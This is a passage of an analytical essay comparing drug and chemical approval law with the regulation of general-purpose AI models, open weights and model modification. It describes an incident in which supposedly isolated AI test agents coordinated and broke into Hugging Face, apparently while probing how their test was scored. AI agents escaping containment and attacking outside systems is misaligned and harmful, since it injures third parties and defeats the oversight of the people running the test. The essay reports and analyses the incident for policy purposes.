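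A safeguard can also make the remaining abuse more dangerous. In 2012, Endo Pharmaceuticals introduced a crush-resistant version of another opioid, Opana ER. Many users switched from snorting it to injecting it, and in 2015 health officials linked shared needles to an HIV outbreak in rural Indiana that infected about 200 people. In 2017, FDA asked Endo to stop selling the drug because its benefits might no longer outweigh its risks. Most of the harm fell on people without a prescription, but FDA still counted it. The request came more than five years after the new version went on sale, and Endo could not have altered the tablets that people already had. Anthropic, by contrast, replaced the filter on Fable 5 for every user in less than three weeks.

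## Products without one intended use or route of exposure

People who crushed and injected OxyContin took the same drug as patients who swallowed it, but for a different use and by a different route. Toxicologists often face this problem because one industrial chemical may go into paint, glue and floor cleaner, so they estimate exposure separately for each use.

### One ratio for each use

Under REACH, the European Union's main law on industrial chemicals, a company that makes or imports at least 10 tonnes of a substance a year normally has to assess its safety. If the substance is hazardous, the company lists the uses it supports, from manufacture to waste disposal. For each use it describes the conditions, such as how long a worker handles the substance and whether there is ventilation, and estimates how much reaches people. It then divides each estimate by the derived no-effect level (DNEL),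 the EU's counterpart to EPA's reference dose:

risk characterisation ratio = estimated exposure ÷ derived no-effect level

The ratio must stay below 1. The chemical in the earlier example had a limit of 0.1 mg/kg a day, so an exposure of 0.02 gives a ratio of 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2. The same chemical can pass in one use and fail in another:

| Use | Exposure (mg/kg a day) | Limit (mg/kg a day) | Ratio |
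|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers clean a kitchen with a spray | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Workers degrease metal parts by hand | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Workers do the same job with gloves and an extractor fan | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Workers have a higher limit because the EU's default factor for differences between people is 5 for them and 10 for the general public, which includes children and the sick. A company with these results can support the degreasing job only if it tells its customers to use gloves and a fan. Otherwise it has to advise against that use.

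Ratios for different routes add up. If the person with the spray also absorbs 0.05 mg/kg a day through the skin, the total is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Another 0.04 mg/kg a day from drinking water adds 0.4 and brings the total to 1.1, which is over the limit of 1 even though each source is acceptable alone.

Some solvents have hundreds of uses, and the original maker can't know them all. REACH therefore moves part of the burden down the supply chain. Suppliers send their customers conditions of use. A customer whose use falls outside those conditions can ask the supplier to cover it, and otherwise must normally do its own assessment. American law requires EPA to consider the uses that companies intend, those already known, and those it can reasonably foresee. For methylene chloride, a solvent found in paint strippers, EPA examined 53 uses and found that 52 contributed to an unreasonable risk. In 2024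 it banned all the consumer uses and most of the industrial ones, more than seven years after it had chosen the chemical for evaluation.

The many uses make this work slow, but the calculation still succeeds because there are few routes of exposure. Methylene chloride reaches people through the lungs, the skin or the mouth no matter how they use it, and the harm depends on the dose. One limit for each route therefore covers every use, including uses nobody has thought of yet.

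### The same sum for a general-purpose model

A developer who tried to fill in the formula for a general-purpose model would get stuck quickly:

| Term | Solvent in a cleaning spray | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | The company lists them | Users keep inventing them |
| Exposure | 0.02 mg/kg a day | Sessions for each use, which the developer of a hosted model can count only after release |
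| Limit | 0.1 mg/kg a day | No value |
| Ratio | 0.2 | No value |

Suppose the developer sorts a million sessions and finds that 600,000 were about programming, 60,000 about health and 400 about dangerous viruses. The developer can't add these into one measure of exposure, because sessions about programming and sessions about viruses don't expose people to the same thing. It is even harder to set a safe limit, because no number of sessions corresponds to a harmless dose. A single session might be enough to help one attacker past an obstacle, while 60,000 health sessions might do more good than harm. The people at risk are also not always the ones using the model. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the users of an AI system, often a company or a public agency, from its subjects, the people it is used on.

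Once somebody states a use, researchers can assign values to the terms. For example, a program that suggests insulin doses to hospital nurses might make 20,000 suggestions a year, of which two in every 1,000, or 40, are dangerous. If nurses catch 90% of those, four reach patients. If the hospital's nurses made eight such errors in the same number of cases without the program, the hospital could use eight as its limit, which gives a ratio of 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. Researchers could measure every number in this calculation before the program went on sale. They could not do the same for the underlying model, which other people might be using for unrelated tasks such as writing poems.

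### Intended use and off-label prescribing

In the United States, whether a product counts as a drug or medical device depends largely on its intended use, meaning the use that the people responsible for selling it have in mind. The FDA infers this from evidence such as labels, advertising and the product's design. Peppermint oil is a flavouring, for example, but it counts as a drug if it is sold to treat irritable bowels. EU device law has a similar concept, the intended purpose, which comes from the manufacturer's label, instructions and promotional material.

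The intended use also determines what evidence a company needs. To sell a migraine drug, for example, it has to recruit people with migraines for its trials. Because the company chooses the intended use, it has some control over its own burden of proof. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature did not require a submission to FDA before release. If the company had claimed the same software could adjust a diabetic's treatment, it would probably have needed one.

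The concept of intended use is hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant because its developer promises help with almost anything and doesn't specifically claim a medical use. Under FDA's regulations, a company doesn't intend an unapproved use merely because it knows that doctors prescribe its product that way. By similar reasoning, a developer might know that many users describe their symptoms to its chatbot and still not intend a medical use.

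Drug approval has never covered every use of a drug. Doctors have long prescribed approved drugs off-label, meaning for a disease, at a dose or to a group of patients that the label does not cover. This is legal in the United States because FDA controls what companies may sell and claim but leaves the practice of medicine to doctors. David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford estimated that about a fifth of American prescriptions for 160 common drugs in 2001 were off-label, and that about three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support.

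Off-label use can also harm patients. Tewodros Eguale and colleagues followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec and found that harmful side effects were 44% more frequent when doctors prescribed off-label. The excess was concentrated in uses without strong evidence, and well-supported off-label uses were about as safe as approved ones. Occasionally the harm is much greater. FDA had approved fenfluramine and phentermine separately as short-term diet drugs, and in the 1990s doctors prescribed them together, often for many months. In 1997, after doctors at the Mayo Clinic reported damaged heart valves in patients on the combination, the makers withdrew fenfluramine and a close relative.

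Drug law can tolerate off-label use because the gap between tested and untested uses is fairly narrow. The company has already shown what the drug does to the body at a known dose, and it may not advertise the untested uses. The decision to go beyond the label is made by a trained doctor, whom the patient can sue. People often use general-purpose models for untested tasks without any such professional involved, and the developer has usually advertised the model for a broad range of uses. Scaffolding is closer to the combination of fenfluramine and phentermine, since connecting two separately tested products can create a hazard that neither set of tests looked for.

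### FDA's problem with open-ended devices

FDA now has to apply these concepts to medical devices that contain generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content. On 18 August 2026, it asked for public advice in a discussion paper from its device centre, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In the paper, FDA explains why its own methods may not work, which is unusual for an approval regulator to do in public. FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance or a proposal, and that it leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it describes.

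A device can have a clear intended use and still accept any input. A program that advises people with diabetes has to respond to whatever a patient types, and a conversation that begins with recipes may end with insulin doses. Manufacturers have normally tested software on a representative sample of inputs. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that FDA thinks the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical". FDA also lists uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use among the risks.

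FDA therefore asks whether it should evaluate such a device somewhat as medicine evaluates a doctor. Medical students sit examinations on a sample of what they need to know, and then treat patients under supervision. Similarly, the manufacturer would first run the device through a set of benchmarks covering medical knowledge, safe behaviour, communication and performance across different groups of patients. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten such elements. One tests whether the device stays within its intended use when somebody tries to manipulate it, and refusing too many legitimate requests also counts as a failure.

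Clinical confirmation would come next. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes methods ranging from running the device on old patient records to a randomised trial. Shadow deployment falls between these, with the device working on real cases but its answers not influencing anyone's care. FDA would expect stronger evidence for riskier devices.

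FDA would judge that risk on two scales. One is autonomy, which runs from giving information, to directing somebody to act, to acting alone. The other runs from limited to severe consequences if the output is wrong. Innolitics gives some of FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on both scales. Telling a patient with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high even though the device only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the rating of an answer that tells the patient what to do. Autonomy is partly comparable to exposure to a chemical, because a wrong answer is more likely to reach the patient when nobody checks it.

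### Can an examination stand in for testing every use?

Examining doctors works partly because human abilities go together. A candidate who answers hard questions about heart disease has almost certainly learned the easy things as well, and years of supervised practice come before and after the test. A language model's abilities may be much more uneven. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) recalls that an early version of ChatGPT scored a pass on the US medical licensing examination in 2023, and clinicians are in no danger of losing their jobs three years later. The score did not measure readiness to practise.

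A sample of questions also has to match the mix of cases in real use. Suppose a device answers 99.5% of routine questions correctly but only 70% of questions about chest pain. If 5% of the test questions are about chest pain, its score is

0.95 × 99.5% + 0.05 × 70% ≈ 98.0%

If a clinic then uses the device where 20% of the questions are about chest pain, the figure becomes

0.80 × 99.5% + 0.20 × 70% = 93.6%

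The proportion of wrong answers has risen from 2.0% to 6.4%, although the device has not changed. A manufacturer could report the two kinds of question separately, and FDA wants results for particular abilities and groups of patients. But someone would first have to identify chest pain as a weak point.

FDA also has to choose a pass mark. It suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". This standard is attainable, but it doesn't account for scale. A device's blind spot is present in every hospital that bought it, whereas a mediocre doctor harms only his own patients. Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on a law firm's blog, that FDA has skipped the earlier question of how to write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Manufacturers normally derive their acceptance criteria from these requirements,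 so her question corresponds to asking where the limit in the chemical formula comes from.

Because tests before sale will leave so much unknown, FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at that stage in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices through FDA, strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version of the software and one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. The argument is sound as far as information goes, but FDA would have less leverage over the company once the device was on sale, just as it has less leverage over drug makers that owe it follow-up studies. Lenz notes that FDA's device centre has offered a similar exchange before and has been reluctant to go through with it.

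### What the comments objected to

FDA took comments until 19 October. It received more than 500, with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. One of the more detailed comments came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers and developers of foundation models.

The Chamber rejects generalised competence because it worries that a certificate of competence would imply human-like ability. It wants FDA to test a device on named tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to call a doctor, and to record where the device is and isn't reliable. The objection is reasonable, and testing named tasks is closer to how FDA has always treated intended use. But patients can still ask about other things, so the manufacturer would still have to show what the device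 does with questions outside the list.

The Chamber's other main objection is that FDA gives no consistent basis for placing a device on either of the two risk scales, though it supports having two. It fears that a small difference in how a device is described could greatly change the burden of proof, and that manufacturers would design their products around the boundary instead of the risk. Chemical law has similar boundaries, such as REACH's 10 tonnes a year, and regulators tolerate the distortion partly because anyone can weigh a chemical. But two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a chatbot's answer informs or directs a patient. The Chamber asks for worked examples from different branches of medicine, which would help, and warns against assuming that a device is riskier just because patients use it.

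Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that lawyers outside the consultation doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. American states, not FDA, license doctors. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA does not explain which functions of generative AI would count as devices. For a general-purpose chatbot that people happen to ask about their health, these questions matter more than any detail of the examination.

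### Approving applications but not base models

FDA would examine the finished product in the form patients encounter and would not approve the foundation model inside it. This fits the view in an AI Now Institute memo, written after the institute convened experts on FDA and on AI, who did not always agree. The institute thinks FDA's approach carries over most directly to applications, where checking that a product is safe and effective for its purpose is most feasible. For base models, it sees "potentially intractable" difficulties, such as identifying all possible harms in advance. It suggests that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk might be a better guide for base models, and it would at least require developers to document them.

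The argument depends on applications having bounded uses. Many do, such as software that reads one kind of X-ray. But FDA's paper is about applications, and FDA can't test their full range of inputs either. A narrow use makes the checking tractable, but an application can be nearly as open-ended as the model inside it. A general chatbot is an application in the ordinary sense, so a rule covering every application would face the same difficulties that led AI Now to exclude base models.

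AI Now is right that nobody can list every harm from a base model, but a regulator may not need the full list. Some decisions in chemical law hardly depend on uses. REACH does not accept an exposure ratio for substances that persist in the environment, accumulate in living tissue and are toxic, because nobody can reliably estimate a safe long-term level. Companies must instead keep releases to a minimum. Under EU pesticide law, regulators generally refuse an active substance that is known or presumed to cause cancer in people unless exposure is negligible. A regulator could treat a few named capabilities of a base model in the same way. This approach shares the drawback that a rule based on hazard alone also rules out safe uses. For example, the knowledge that would help somebody make a virus also helps people who develop vaccines.

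The argument for application-level approval is weakest for misuse. Someone who wants help with an attack can question the model directly, without a specialised application, so approving a medical product built on the same model would not stop them. Application-level approval is suited to mistakes in ordinary use, such as a wrong insulin dose.

It also assumes that the company making the application can find out enough about the model it builds on. FDA suggests that developers could voluntarily file confidential information about a foundation model, which device manufacturers could then cite with permission. Ingredient suppliers already do this under drug law, and FDA reviews such a file only when a drug application relies on it. But ingredient suppliers depend on drug companies for their business, so they have good reason to cooperate. Device manufacturers are a small part of an AI developer's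 business, and FDA itself acknowledges, in words quoted by Innolitics, that model developers may have "limited incentive to disclose". If they don't disclose, each manufacturer must test its device without being able to inspect the model inside it, and the developer may also change that model without asking. The compulsory documentation that AI Now demands would remedy the lack of disclosure better than a voluntary file.

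### Exposure before anything is on sale

All these arrangements apply to a product that someone intends to sell for a particular use. In 2026, AI agents still in testing or training reached outsiders' computer systems. In June, agents reached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

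Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI did not intend to attack Hugging Face, so a rule based on intended use would not cover the incident. Hugging Face was not a customer, so it could not have protected itself by declining to buy the agents.

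Drug development also exposes people before sale, but drug law covers that stage separately. It requires FDA review before the first human trial, and the volunteers in the trial have agreed to take part. The people at Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and an approval required only before release would have come too late for them.

Chemical law also covers exposure before sale, because manufacturing is one of the uses that a company has to assess, and its own workers are often the people most exposed. But the law is lenient about research. REACH requires no registration for a substance that a company makes in quantities below one tonne a year, and larger amounts can be exempt for several years while the company develops a product. This makes sense for chemicals, since a few grams in a laboratory can usually expose only a few people. A developer can't limit the risk by testing a small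 amount of an AI model, because the version under test is as capable as the version on sale. The test version may be more dangerous, because testers often switch off the safeguards to find out what it can do.

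## Model weights that can be copied and not recalled

The supply of a new chemical grows only when somebody makes more, which takes raw materials, equipment and skill. Customers use up what they buy, so a regulator who closes the factory soon cuts off most exposure.

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them perfectly for almost nothing, and running the model doesn't wear it out. The user must pay for computing power, but that can be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares the cost of running two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, cost $0.28.

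Many people want open weights because they can be copied and not recalled. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers without sending patients' data elsewhere. It can rely on the model for years because no provider can change it or switch it off, but this also means nobody can switch off a criminal's copy.

### Three withdrawals

In September 2004, Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after a trial found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients on the drug as among those on placebo. About two million people were taking it. Merck told doctors and pharmacies to stop supplying it and offered refunds for unused tablets. Some patients no doubt kept their tablets, but anyone who ignored the warning would have run out within weeks or months.

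A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic cut off every user in under five hours.

Withdrawing published weights is much harder. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft released the model WizardLM-2 and took the files down within about a day, saying they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the weights and reposted them elsewhere.

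| | Drug recall | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the product | Pharmacies and patients | The developer or its partners | Unknown people |
| What the company can do | Stop supply, ask for returns | Switch the model off | Delete its own copy, ask others to do the same |
| When use ends | As supplies run out | Within hours | When the last holder chooses |
| Can the company repair the product? | In new batches | Yes, for everyone | Only for people who accept the new version |

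Deleting the official copy still reduces casual use, because large companies and hosting services usually respect a legal request. But the people a regulator worries about most are the least likely to comply. According to AISI, once the weights are public, a developer's options to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model are "lost permanently".

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can refuse a safe model, which costs the public its benefits, or approve a dangerous one, which costs the public the harm. Let *p* be the chance, on the evidence so far, that the model is dangerous. Let B be the benefit lost by refusing a safe model and L the net loss from approving a dangerous one. Approval has the lower expected cost if *p* × L is less than (1 − *p*) × B, which means

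*p* < B ÷ (B + L)

Better tests change the estimate of *p*, while the power to withdraw a model reduces *L* because the harm stops sooner. A lower *L* raises the highest *p* the regulator can accept, so weaker evidence is enough.

This example fits the two-period model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024). Suppose an AI model produces 1 unit of benefit a year for two years, and a dangerous one also does 10 units of harm a year, for a net loss of 9 a year. The danger becomes obvious by the end of the first year, and the second year counts for 90% as much as the first. The benefit at stake is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If the model is hosted, the regulator can withdraw it after a year, so the loss L is 9. If the weights are public, the harm continues and L is 9 + 0.9 × 9 = 17.1.

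| Case | B | L | Highest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, withdrawn after a year | 1.9 | 9 | 17.4% |
| Weights published | 1.9 | 17.1 | 10.0% |
| Either, if the danger is one catastrophe costing 1,000 in the first year | 1.9 | about 1,000 | 0.2% |

If the tests leave a 15% chance that the model is dangerous, the regulator should approve it as a hosted model but not let the developer publish the weights. Hosting is worth approving despite an expected loss of half a unit in the first year, because the regulator learns in that year whether to allow a second. If the benefits and harms continued indefinitely at the same discount, the limit for the hosted model would rise to 53%, while the limit for published weights would stay at 10%.

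The last row of the table limits this argument. Withdrawal reduces harm that builds up over time, such as fraud or bad medical advice. It does not help with a pandemic that starts before anyone notices the problem, so for that kind of harm a hosted model needs almost as much proof as a published one. Hosting does offer a chance to block the attacker beforehand, which lowers *p*.

The example also assumes that use reveals the danger. Gans contrasts this with the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), in which society learns about the risks over time whether or not anyone adopts the technology. If society can learn as much by waiting as by using the technology, a regulator has a better case for delay. AI probably involves both kinds of learning, since laboratories can measure a model's hacking ability before release but can't observe how millions of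 people will use it.

Economists who study approval have drawn a similar distinction. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, describe a regulator with separate cut-offs for abandoning a product, adopting it and withdrawing it later. They build on an older theory by the statistician Abraham Wald, which treated adoption as irreversible and had no cut-off for withdrawal. Wald's theory fits published weights, which can't be recalled, while the newer one fits hosted models, which can be withdrawn, though it fits them less well as hospitals and banks come to depend on them. Competition authorities face a similar difficulty with mergers, which are very hard to undo. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, work out when a regulator in that position should promise not to reopen a case.

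### Hosting a model before publishing it

In Gans's model, a planner who can't reverse adoption often does best by starting small. With the numbers above, immediate full adoption is best only if the chance of danger is below about 5.5%. Nobody can publish weights a little at a time, but a developer can host the model first and publish the weights later. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends publishing weights only after a closed release has run for long enough without substantial harm.

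Hosting first delays the extra benefits of openness, such as private use and independent research. If *p* is 5%, a year's delay avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.9 × 9, or about 0.4 units. Publishing at once is then better only if openness would add more than about 40% to the hosted model's benefits in the first year. Openness may add that much for a modest model whose internals thousands of researchers want to study, but this is less likely for a very capable model that most customers are happy to rent.

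However, a year of hosting a model without harm might show only that its filters and account bans worked, and people who download the weights can remove those safeguards. The developer would also need evidence about the model without its safeguards, such as an uplift trial or a count of the dangerous requests that the filters blocked.

### A refused model can still escape

Drug companies abandon most of the molecules they test. These failures "sit on the 'shelf'", as Carpenter and Ezell put it, and there is little risk that anyone will seize and use them. Stealing an unreleased model's weights would be more dangerous than stealing a few kilograms of a drug that didn't work, because the thief would have the whole model, including abilities that the developer had judged too dangerous to sell.

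Weights have already leaked. In February 2023, Meta began giving its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the files on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of one of its models. Neither model was dangerous by today's standards, but more capable ones will attract more skilled thieves. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 methods of attack and thought that protection against the most capable states was not yet feasible.

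Refusing approval does not reduce the risk to zero if the model can be stolen. If there is a 10% chance that somebody steals a dangerous model and uses it as freely as published weights, refusal still leaves 10% of L. The regulator would have to require the developer to secure or delete the weights. An approval rule that applies only at release would not address the risk of theft, which is why Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need permission earlier, for a large training run, for certain later modifications or for running the data centre that stores the model.

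American law already regulates the possession of dangerous pathogens. Laboratories that hold anthrax or certain other agents must register, submit the staff who handle them to background checks, and report any loss or theft. These rules apply even if a laboratory never intends to sell a product, because the sample itself is hazardous and can be grown into more, much as model weights can be copied.

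### What the last release excuses

Developers of open models often argue from marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) measures against existing alternatives, including closed models. The argument is that nobody can recall weights, so if an open model that can help with some attack is already on thousands of computers, refusing another model with the same ability protects hardly anyone. The next developer therefore needs to show only that its model is no more dangerous than the last, which is much easier than showing that it is safe.

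For example, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how well it answered questions about the practical problems of dangerous biology, and also tried to make it more dangerous by fine-tuning. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on those questions the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about the same as open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Only the comparison with the other open models supports the argument that the release added little risk. People could reach the closed model only through OpenAI's safeguards, so an open model that equalled it could still add a great deal of risk.

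The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. It also warns that a comparison on the day of release doesn't settle how much harm will follow, since other people may fine-tune the model and weaken its protections. The framework reserves the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models, so a model far ahead of every open rival but just behind the best closed one would not receive that testing.

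The baseline can also drift upward, as it can in Anthropic's jailbreak scale. Suppose a regulator accepts any release that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk. After 15 releases that each add 5%, the total risk has more than doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), though every developer met the standard. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends that companies or regulators first set a stable level of tolerable risk, so they can judge each marginal increase against it.

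American device law has let the same thing happen. A company can often avoid a clinical trial by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, so small changes can add up until the latest device differs greatly from the first. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced one all-metal hip implant back through a chain of 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. DePuy, the maker, recalled the implant in 2010 after about one patient in eight needed a repeat operation within five years.

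A fixed limit is harder to justify once somebody has published a model beyond it, because refusing an equal one then burdens its developer and gains little safety. Keeping the limit would still prevent the next increase and stop regulators from treating a dangerous release as the new normal. I expect developers to press hardest for an exception once such a model is out, so whoever writes the rule would have to specify in advance who may move the limit and on what evidence.

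### How far behind the open models are

The lag between closed and open models shows how fast the baseline moves. Estimates vary with the measure and the date:

| Measurement | Published | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the general lag of open-weight models behind closed ones had widened slightly since October 2025, when it was about three months. AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed. It measured 4 months on short tasks and almost 7 on simulated attacks against whole networks, where it had fewer tests and less confidence. The most recent measurement is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*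 (Raschka, 2026). On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier.

The true lag could be shorter, because AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' abilities and so probably underestimated them slightly. It could also be longer. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, and Raschka adds that companies may reach a score privately before they release anything.

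On any of these figures, a regulator who approves a hosted model because of its strong safeguards can expect similar abilities to appear without those safeguards within about a year, and possibly within a few months. AISI treats this interval as time for defenders to prepare. A developer refused permission to release an open-weight model would have to wait roughly as long before arguing that the model no longer adds anything to what is already available.

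### Developers in other countries

An American regulator can stop a foreign drug at the port and refuse shipments from a factory that won't admit inspectors, but people can download foreign model weights directly. Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules would matter far more for AI than for medicines, because a model from a loosely regulated country can cause harm everywhere. The strongest open models now come mostly from China. Raschka found the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a rule that bound only American developers would not have covered the most capable open model.

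Governments can still test foreign models after release. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, though well behind the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3 together and found that its safeguards did not block requests to develop attacks. Under approval regulation, that finding would probably have stopped the release, but here the agencies could only warn people.

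A government could forbid its own companies to host or use such a model, but the ban would mostly affect people who obey it, including some defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk management, thinks this is overstated because attackers change tactics faster than a hospital can respond.

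Governments have more control over the computer chips that developers need. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the United States has tightened its rules on data centres in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, and that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases as a result. American companies are also trying to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The article estimates that the chip rules and the efforts against distillation could together widen the Chinese models' lag to nine months. This would delay foreign developers, but it would not make any of them prove that its model was safe.

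Chemical law offers a better precedent. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. The restrictions worked partly because a few companies made the chemicals and had to ship them. The same is true of advanced chips but not of model weights, which can be copied.

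### Chemicals that persist and genes that spread

Some substances cannot be recalled. PFAS, a family of thousands of fluorine compounds used in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam, barely break down in nature. 3M was the main American maker of one of them, PFOS. When it announced in 2000 that it would stop production, the chemical was already in water, soil and the blood of almost everyone tested.

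European law requires less proof of harm for substances that persist. Under REACH, a substance that is very persistent and builds up strongly in living tissue can count as a "substance of very high concern" without any evidence that it is toxic. In 2023, five European countries proposed restricting about 10,000 PFAS as a group, mainly because they persist. A similar rule for AI would raise the burden of proof for open release because it can't be reversed, even if nobody had shown that the particular model was dangerous.

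The total amount of PFAS stops growing when production stops, whereas copies of a model can multiply after its developer stops distributing it. The average level of PFOS in Americans' blood fell by more than 85% over about two decades. But PFOS does not become less toxic with age, while an old model's hacking skills become somewhat less useful as companies fix the flaws it can find. The model's knowledge of biology probably stays useful for longer.

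Gene drives are a closer comparison to model weights because they copy themselves. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals. In 2018, Andrea Crisanti's group at Imperial College London reported that a drive that sterilises female mosquitoes had wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations. The same drive might greatly reduce malaria in Africa, so many people could die if regulators wrongly refused it.

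Small field trials usually limit the harm from a mistake, but a gene drive might spread from a trial until it amounts to a full release. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences therefore advised researchers to move in stages from the laboratory to confined sites, and found too little evidence to support releasing any gene drive into the environment. Mosquitoes carrying a gene drive can also cross borders, and in 2018 the members of the UN biodiversity convention agreed that anyone planning a release should seek the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. Open weights reach people in every country at once, and developers do not ask for their consent.

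Some biologists design gene drives from several linked parts, each of which depends on another that is inherited in the ordinary way, so that the drive weakens and dies out after some generations. A regulator could approve such a drive on weaker evidence because a mistake would be temporary. AI developers have no proven way to make published weights expire, and a user could remove a software lock or keep an old copy. For now, a developer who wants a release to be temporary has to host the model.

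## Capability that grows after release

An approved drug keeps the same molecule, but an AI model may gain a web browser, a longer memory and further training after approval, and some of that training may be done by people unknown to the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell list the difficulty of defining the regulated product among the reasons drug-style approval may fit AI badly.

### When a changed model is a new product

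People change a finished model mainly by fine-tuning it, adding scaffolding or giving it new tools. Only fine-tuning changes the weights, though a model may need a little fine-tuning to learn to use a tool.

A regulator needs some way to tell which changes to an AI system matter. If the regulated unit is the file of weights, one extra training step creates a new unit, even if the model behaves exactly as before. A new scaffold leaves the file unchanged, even if it lets the model do far more, as a better harness could for GPT-6 Astra. If the regulator instead treats every combination of weights and software as a new unit, it will have far too much to approve. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Hugging Face already hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, and that many seem to be modified versions of others.

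### Converting a change into training compute

An improvement of ten points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with ten points on a history test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as a common unit, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Let C be the compute that went into the original model. Let C′ be the compute that an unmodified model of the same family would need to match the improved one. Then

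compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model of about 6 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³, so

gain > (3.1 × 10²³) ÷ (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

The result is a lower bound because Toolformer outperformed GPT-3 rather than matching it. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ operations, less than 0.1% of the original training.

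| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates, none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
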